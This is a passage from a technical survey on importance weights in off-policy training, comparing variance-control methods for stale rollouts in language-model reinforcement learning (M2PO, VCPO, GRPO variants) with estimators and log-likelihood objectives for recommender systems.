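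In tests by Huang and colleagues, M2PO collapsed on school mathematics problems with rollouts up to 12 updates old. The share of tokens it kept fluctuated widely and sometimes fell to almost none. Huang and colleagues caution that their batches mixed rollouts of different ages, whereas the original M2PO experiments seem to have used a fixed age. Older rollouts tend to have larger ratios, so a mixed batch can lose most of its old tokens at once.

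### Slowing down when the effective sample size falls

Huang's group use a high cap and change the size of the update instead. Their method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), caps each whole-response weight at 8, subtracts the variance-minimising baseline, and multiplies the learning rate by

√(ESS of this batch / ESS in on-policy training)

The learning rate scales with the square root of the effective sample size, which is computed from the uncapped weights. If the effective sample size falls from 512 to 128, the learning rate halves. This scaling comes from a common rule for language model optimisers, which raises the learning rate with the square root of the batch size.

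This slows training only on unreliable batches. A learning rate ten times lower throughout also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. A penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent collapse, and it reduced the best accuracy.

The next table compares VCPO on stale rollouts with fully synchronous training:

| Task | Maximum age of rollouts | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
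|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown puzzles | 10 updates | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 updates | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 updates | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The largest reduction in GPU hours, a factor of 2.5, came partly from asynchronous sampling and partly from training for fewer steps. The VCPO run took 220 steps, compared with 300 for the synchronous run, and used about 1.8 times fewer GPU hours per step.

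VCPO stayed stable with rollouts up to 12 updates old, while most of the other methods collapsed. Huang's group deliberately made this test harsh by using older graphics processors, which increase the mismatch between sampler and trainer. Among the simple remedies, capping whole-response weights at 8 delayed collapse the longest, and masking whole responses removed nearly all of the training data. In a separate test, VCPO also stayed stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old. Removing either its learning-rate rule or its baseline made training less stable.

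These experiments show that controlling variance helps, but excessive variance may not be the only cause of collapse. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) attributes the failure of GRPO on old data to drift in the later parts of responses with negative advantages, and stabilises training with a simple filter. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs with different random seeds all collapsed in the same batch of rollouts, after following nearly identical curves. If a few randomly sampled responses usually triggered collapse, its timing would probably vary more between seeds.

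Counterfactual risk minimisation, M2PO and VCPO control variance in different ways. Counterfactual risk minimisation adds a variance penalty that changes which policy scores best, so its gradient can pull a policy back towards the old one. M2PO changes which tokens the model learns from. VCPO's learning-rate rule only shortens the step, which still points towards the responses with the largest weights.

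### Pooling similar items

Other estimators address the inability of IPS to learn from clicks on similar items. *Marginalised IPS* (MIPS), as Saito, Ren and Joachims (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling*, describe it, pools items by features such as genre. If c(y) is the group that contains item y, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ [π(c(y)|x) / μ(c(y)|x)] · r

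Here π(c|x) is the total probability that the policy gives to the items in the group. MIPS is unbiased if the old policy covers every group that the new policy might use and if the reward depends only on the group.

The second assumption is demanding, since it implies that all comedies are equally good for a given user. OffCEM, the estimator that Saito and colleagues propose, relaxes it by adding a model f that predicts the reward of each item:

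(1/n) Σ { [π(c(y)|x) / μ(c(y)|x)] · (r − f(x, y)) + Σ π(a|x) · f(x, a) }

The inner sum runs over all items a. The doubly robust estimator, which the music recommender study used for evaluation, has the same form but uses the individual item's ordinary weight.

Suppose that the old policy chose uniformly from a million items in 1,000 groups of equal size. The new policy always shows one item with a click rate of 3%, and its group averages 1%. The model predicts 5% for the item and 3% for the group on average, so both predictions are two points too high:

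| Estimator | Second moment of the weight | Average estimate | Condition for no bias, besides support |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 1,000,000 | 3% | None |
| MIPS | 1,000 | 1% | Items in a group earn the same reward |
| OffCEM | 1,000 | 1% − 3% + 5% = 3% | The model predicts differences within groups correctly |
| Doubly robust | 1,000,000 | 3% − 5% + 5% = 3% | None |

OffCEM is correct here because the model's error is the same for the whole group. The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the propensities or the model is correct. But its weights are as large as those of IPS, so random variation in the clicks can still overwhelm the estimate. In experiments on synthetic and classification data, OffCEM was more accurate than both MIPS and the doubly robust estimator, especially with many actions.

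Shimizu and Forastiere (2023) propose a similar combination in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*. They state that it is unbiased if either the MIPS assumptions hold or the reward model is correct. But their bias formula shows that the MIPS assumptions are enough only if the model also predicts the same reward for items with the same features. If every item in the example had a click rate of 1%, MIPS would correctly estimate 1%, but adding the model's prediction would change the estimate to 1% − 3% + 5% = 3%.

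The size of the groups controls the balance between bias and variance. In Sachdeva, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Policy Convolution*, a small example has four items with rewards of 5, 10, 15 and 20 and a log of ten rows:

| Grouping | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each item separately | about 0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
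| Two pairs | 4.6 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| All four together | 16 | 2.6 | 18.6 |

When all four items are in one group, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the old policy's average reward. The method generalises grouping by averaging each policy's probabilities over similar items. In larger tests, using different amounts of averaging for the old and new policies gave the most accurate estimates.

### Learned critics and equivalent responses

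The critic in PPO is also a model that reduces variance. Because it is a neural network, it can generalize from one prompt to similar ones. Subtracting its prediction has the same effect on the gradient as using a doubly robust estimator whose model ignores the chosen output.

The full doubly robust estimator uses a model as a baseline, as a critic does, but its second term also includes predicted rewards for outputs that are missing from the log. An ordinary critic doesn't compare possible next tokens, so it provides no training signal for a token that the sampler never produced. COPC, which reweights the critic's predictions for stale rollouts, is closer to the sequential form of doubly robust estimation, but it also learns only from sampled tokens.

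MIPS weights groups of equivalent items, but none of the language model methods discussed here does the same with responses. GEPO's groups contain all the responses to one prompt, whether or not they are similar. The MIPS approach would suit mathematics problems where a program checks only the final answer. Two responses with the same answer then earn the same reward, so grouping responses by answer would satisfy the main assumption of MIPS exactly.

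The weight is hard to compute for a language model. A recommender can add up the probabilities of 1,000 comedies, but the probability that a language model will answer "12" is a sum over every possible solution that ends in 12. The trainer could estimate that sum by sampling many responses from the current model, but could then train on those responses directly and would have less need for the old ones.

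## How much the weights matter for the policy that is learned

A more accurate estimate of a policy's value doesn't always produce a better policy in training. In both fields, several experiments that removed some or all of the importance weight produced policies that were just as good or better. In other experiments, removing it made the policy much worse.

### Keeping the clipping and dropping the weight

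PPO and GRPO use the importance ratio both to determine whether a token still gets a gradient and to scale that gradient. A version without weights keeps the clipping but replaces the scaling factor with 1. For example, with an advantage of +1 and a clipping range of 0.2, the gradient for a token with a ratio of 1.1 is multiplied by 1 instead of 1.1. A token with a ratio of 1.3 gets no gradient in either version.

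*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared clipped training with and without the weights, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems. In one setting, the sampler received new parameters every 16 updates and each batch waited for another 8, so rollouts were between 8 and 23 updates old. In the most extreme setting, all rollouts came from the initial model. With a clipping range of 0.2, the two versions gave nearly identical results, while REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient with neither weights nor clipping, collapsed. Results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools.

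The narrow range partly explains why the weights made so little difference. A good token with a ratio of 1.2 loses only a sixth of its weight when the multiplier becomes 1. The weight changes more only for tokens whose probability has moved in the wrong direction, such as a good token with a ratio of 0.5.

Yao and colleagues then widened the range to 0.4–3 for the version without weights. This version learned faster and stayed stable except when all the data came from the initial model. GRPO still learned more slowly when they raised its learning rate. These results don't show whether weights would help under the wide range, where ratios can differ much more.

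Training also depended on which tokens the clipping rule dropped. When a mask dropped every token whose ratio was outside the range, regardless of its advantage, the policy learned quickly at first but tended to collapse later. Training was more stable when, as in PPO, tokens outside the range kept their gradient if their probability had moved in the opposite direction to the one their advantage favored.

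For GSPO, the same group trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with rollouts up to seven updates old. The learning curves with and without the sequence weight mostly overlapped. The clipping range was 0.9994 to 1.0008, so nearly all the remaining weights were close to 1.

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) got similar results on Countdown puzzles with two updates per batch. Removing the weight hardly affected stability and slowed progress only slightly, but training became unstable without clipping. The exception was a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. It stayed stable for 300 steps without clipping.

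They also found that GRPO collapsed within 800 steps when the trainer used each batch only once. They attribute this to the lack of a trust region, since the ratio is then always 1 and clipping never takes effect. But the ratio is exactly 1 only because the trainer recomputes the denominator, so an uncorrected mismatch between the trainer and the sampler could also be the cause. In the Qwen team's experiments with one update per batch, a policy gradient with token weights and no clipping was the most stable method.

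Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization does not need probabilities from the old policy. It drops a response if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above about 0.86, and trains on the rest without importance weights. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 26.0% for one model and 34.0% for another, compared with 25.5% and 33.0% for GRPO. Training took about 18% less time.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, set all of GRPO's weights to 1 for a four-billion-parameter model. Final accuracy was comparable, and entropy fell more slowly. When the weights were used, the average ratio of a response was only about 1.0004.

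They argue that the ratio has little to correct in GRPO, because all tokens in a response share one advantage, and that it instead acts as a weight that can emphasise the wrong tokens. If a good token's probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, its weight is only 1/9, although it needs a large update to recover. The claim that the ratio has little to correct goes too far, since a shared advantage, averaged over many responses, still reflects how useful a token is. Their experiments are more persuasive, because their method outperformed several GRPO-based methods even though it reverses the weighting of good tokens, which makes no sense as a correction for old data.

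### What an update without weights aims for

Yao and colleagues also explain why such an update can make sense on old data. They start from the current policy π_t and look for the policy π that maximises

average reward − τ · KL(π‖π_t)

where τ sets the cost of moving away from π_t. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_t(y) · e^(r(y)/τ). Taking logarithms shows that the quantity

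r(y) − τ · log( π(y) / π_t(y) )

must be the same for every response. A training loss can therefore penalise the squared differences in this quantity between sampled responses. At the start, π equals π_t, so the logarithms are zero and only the reward differences remain. One gradient step then moves the parameters in the direction

Σ_i (r_i − r̄) · ∇ log π(y_i)

where r̄ is the group's average reward. This is the policy gradient with GRPO's baseline and no importance weights. The derivation never assumes that the responses came from π_t.

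It doesn't guarantee that repeated steps lead to the best policy, and the same paper gives a counterexample with three actions. The old policy's average reward is 0.58. Without weights, each action's score in the softmax changes in proportion to μ · (r − 0.58). The last column shows the correct gradient for a policy that currently picks each action a third of the time:

| Action | μ | Reward | Change without weights | Change with weights |
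|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.174 | −0.200 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.132 | +0.067 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.042 | +0.133 |

On a fixed log, the unweighted changes are the same at every step, so training ends at action 2 even though action 3 is better. Fresh data would correct this. Once the policy picks action 2 in 99% of cases and action 3 in 1%, the average reward is 0.802. Action 2 then has a negative advantage, and the policy moves towards action 3.

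How much the weights matter also depends on the type of reward. If a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1, favouring the most common correct answer does not lower the reward, although it reduces variety. Most of the language model experiments above use tasks of this kind. An online shop, by contrast, loses clicks if it favours a common item with a decent click rate over a rare one with a better rate.

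Subtracting the average reward can also partly make up for missing weights. On the two-item log, training on raw clicks without weights settles at a 25% probability for item B. After subtracting the average click rate of 0.24, the change for B is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.24) = +0.036 and the change for A is −0.036, so training moves to B even without weights. With two items, this subtraction always favours the better one, but the three-action example shows that it can fail with more.

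However, an unweighted objective is dangerous without clipping when advantages are negative. As with Kuaishou's dislikes, a bad response keeps a factor of −1 however unlikely it becomes, so training can raise the objective without limit by pushing the response's probability towards zero. PPO stops the update altogether once the ratio falls below a lower limit, which may be why clipping matters so much without the weights.

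### Plateaus and local maxima in recommender training

The case against IPS as a training objective for recommenders is that gradient ascent may fail to find the policy that maximises the estimate. Suppose that only one of K items earns a reward and that the new policy starts by showing all items equally often. With an unlimited log, the IPS estimate is the probability p that the new policy shows that item. The gradient with respect to the item's score is p(1 − p), which is about 1/K at the start.

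Aouali and Sakhi prove that, in this example, 1/p falls by at most 4.5 per step if the step size is no larger than 1. Since 1/p starts at K, reaching a probability of 10% takes at least (K − 10)/4.5 steps. If the objective is log p instead, the gradient is 1 − p, which is close to 1 at the start. The table compares the two with a step size of 1:

| Items | Minimum steps when maximising p | Steps when maximising log p |
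|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 3 |
| 60,000 | about 13,000 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 222,000 | 12 |

According to a second proposition, the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with K when item scores are linear in a set of features. A local maximum is a policy at which any small change lowers the estimate, even though a very different policy would do better.

Both propositions show only that such problems exist, and a typical catalogue may not be one of them. The length of the plateau also depends on the starting policy. If the policy initially shows the best item 1% of the time, the minimum is 20 steps, whatever the size of the catalogue. Language model training starts from a policy that already produces its sampled responses fairly often, so such plateaus are less of a concern. Optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge small gradients, can also shorten the plateau.

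### Weighted log-likelihood objectives

The alternative is to maximise

(1/n) Σ g · log π(y|x)

where g is a positive number that can depend on the reward and the propensity but not on π. For policies with linear scores, this objective is concave, so every local maximum is also a global one. Training a whole neural network loses that guarantee. A recommender that trains only the last layer on top of a fixed network keeps it.

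The objectives differ in the factor that multiplies ∇ log π and in the policy they favour with unlimited data:

| Objective | Factor | Policy it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | r · π/μ | Always the best item that μ can show |
| IPS with a propensity floor | r · π/max(μ, τ) | Always the item with the highest r · μ/max(μ, τ) |
| Reward-weighted log-likelihood | r | Probabilities proportional to r · μ |
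| The same with a propensity floor | r / max(μ, τ) | Probabilities proportional to r · μ/max(μ, τ) |
| Exponential reward weighting | e^(r/β) | Probabilities proportional to μ times the average of e^(r/β) |

The floored log-likelihood drops the numerator of the importance weight but still divides by the propensity, so its success doesn't show that propensities are unnecessary. On the two-item log with a floor of 0.2, the policy it trains shows B 60% of the time, compared with 25% when the propensities are left out. That policy's most likely item is also the one that floored IPS would select, so a site can train with the log-likelihood and then always show the top item.

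A small β makes exponential weighting greedier, as Aouali and Sakhi describe, when each item has a fixed reward, but not when clicks are random. With random clicks, a small β gives a click far more weight than a non-click, so the policy approaches one that chooses each item in proportion to its share of the logged clicks. On the two-item log, lowering β cannot raise B's share above 25%.

The experiments with these objectives used MovieLens (60,000 items and about 133,000 logged rows), Twitch (200,000 items and 400,000 rows) and GoodReads (one million items and 400,000 rows).

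Half of each user's history served as the context, and the other half stayed hidden. A simulated old policy picked one of the 100 items that best matched the context and earned a reward of 1 if that item was in the hidden half.

Training with log-likelihood objectives produced better policies than training with IPS-based ones on all three datasets, and the results varied about ten times less between random seeds. It also worked with every batch size and learning-rate schedule tested, while small changes to these settings could ruin IPS training. However, the log-likelihood objectives were such inaccurate estimates of a policy's value that their errors would not fit on the chart.

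The cleanest evidence that the logarithm itself helps comes from exponential weighting, where replacing log π with π while keeping the same g gave worse policies at every β. The logarithm's advantage was smaller on reduced versions of MovieLens. With up to 500 items, floored IPS learned faster at first, but the floored log-likelihood did better after ten passes through the data. With larger catalogues, the log-likelihood did better throughout.

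When the new policy could choose only from the 100 items that the old policy might have shown, IPS did much better and earned high rewards with every batch size and schedule. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from spreading probability over a huge catalogue for which each user's log had no data.

A comparison between two ways of training OffCEM is harder to interpret. POTEC learns which of 2,000 groups to choose and lets a fixed reward model choose the item within it, while the ordinary method learns a probability for every item. POTEC did better, which Aouali and Sakhi attribute entirely to optimisation because both methods have the same best policy. But the best policy is the same only with an unlimited log. With limited data, a policy with fewer parameters is also less likely to overfit.

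### Local policy improvement

Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, arrive at reward-weighted log-likelihood by a different route. Since w is never smaller than 1 + log w, non-negative rewards give

V(π) = E_μ[w · r] ≥ E_μ[r · (1 + log π − log μ)]

Only the term r · log π depends on the new policy, so maximising this lower bound requires no propensities. The bound equals the old policy's value when π = μ, so any policy that raises it above that value is better than the old one.

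On the two-item log, the bound is highest when the policy shows B 25% of the time. It guarantees that this policy's value is at least 0.262, up from the logging policy's 0.24, and the true value is 0.30. This is a cautious step, since always showing B would be worth 0.60. But if the site deploys each new policy and collects a new log, the odds of showing B triple every round, and B's share rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Liang and Vlassis argue that this gradual approach suits recommenders because companies retrain them often and the old policy is usually decent.

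The main method controls the step size with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the old policy. This leads to weights of e^(A/β), where A is an estimated advantage. A large β keeps the policy close to the old one.

The comparison used 53 million film ratings from the Netflix Prize. The first measure in the table is the average held-out reward, which counts a recommendation only if it matches the film the user rated next. The second uses a model to fill in the missing ratings. The distance from the old policy can range from 0 to 0.69.

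| Method | Held-out reward | Reward with filled-in ratings | Distance from old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated old policy | 0.060 | 0.696 | |
| Reward-weighted log-likelihood | 0.060 | 0.727 | 0.094 |
| Local policy improvement, β = 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.739 | 0.118 |
| Local policy improvement, β = 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.706 | 0.223 |
| IPS weights with a cap of 30 | 0.030 | 0.690 | 0.504 |

Tests on two online shopping datasets compared the same policy gradient with and without weights more directly. On the larger dataset, the item a user bought was among the top 20 recommendations 49.0% of the time without weights and 34.4% with weights capped at 30. For clicked items, the figures were 61.7% and 14.8%. Local policy improvement did better than both, with 54.7% for purchases and 64.3% for clicks.

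These measures favour policies that stay close to recorded behaviour. As Liang and Vlassis acknowledge, low scores don't prove that the weighted policy would do badly with real users. On the filled-in ratings, it scored almost the same as the old policy. The propensities are also a weakness, because the shopping data contain only the items that people clicked or bought, not everything the site showed them. A propensity model trained on such data mixes the site's choices with the users' own, so the weights may have wrongly corrected for the users' choices too.

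### When leaving out the weights does harm

Removing a weight is fairly harmless if clipping already keeps it close to 1. Yao and colleagues compute the ratio relative to the policy that generated the rollouts, so their clipping limits the whole gap caused by staleness. When the trainer recomputes the denominator, clipping does not limit the part of that gap that arose before the recomputation, or the mismatch between the sampling and training programs. In that situation, a capped weight greatly raised accuracy in tests by Li and colleagues, both with an 8-bit sampler and with one that never received new parameters. The experiments that favour dropping the weights did not test sampler mismatch separately.

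Theory supports the weights mainly when the data are nearly fresh. Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove a bound for GRPO with whole-response weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the new policy π improves on the current policy π_k by at least

L − 2 · (1 − σ)/σ · TV(π, μ) − 2 · TV(π_k, μ)

Here L is the average weighted advantage, σ is essentially the standard deviation of the reward for the prompt under μ, and TV is the total variation between two policies' distributions over whole responses. The multiplier 2 · (1 − σ)/σ is 2 if half of the responses are correct, but about 18 if only 1% are. Total variation also approaches its maximum of 1 in long responses, even if each token's distribution changes only a little. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the weights are close to 1, which is when they make the least difference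 to the learned policy.

In one set of experiments, where the sampler received new parameters only once every several iterations, GRPO matched or significantly outperformed on-policy GRPO. This shows that somewhat stale data can be good enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the importance weights.

The weights matter more when the policy is trained on a fixed log, because no new data will correct a policy that has settled on a common but inferior item. In the ten-item simulation by Chen and colleagues, only the policy trained with weights learned to choose the best item. Weights also improved the offline estimates for VK's music recommender. YouTube's live test showed no significant change in viewing time, but that system kept collecting new data.

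A site that drops the importance weights from training still needs IPS, a reward model or an A/B test before it deploys a new policy, because a weighted log-likelihood cannot estimate how many clicks the policy would get. Language model developers can usually sample new responses and score them instead.

### Combinations without a direct test

Token weights may be more or less useful in long tasks with many tool calls than on short mathematics answers, because the corrections that a token ratio leaves out grow with response length. None of these experiments compares training with and without the weights at different response lengths.

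The language model results also come mostly from tasks where answers are either right or wrong. With a reward model that gives graded scores, an unweighted update could favour a common, fairly good response over a rare, better one, as in the three-action example. It is unknown how often this happens when the sampler's parameters are repeatedly updated.

Recommenders still lack a live comparison of weighted log-likelihood and IPS that uses the same recorded propensities and the same shortlist of items for both. Such a test could also include dislikes. The concavity result requires positive values of g, so it doesn't cover objectives that push the policy away from bad items.
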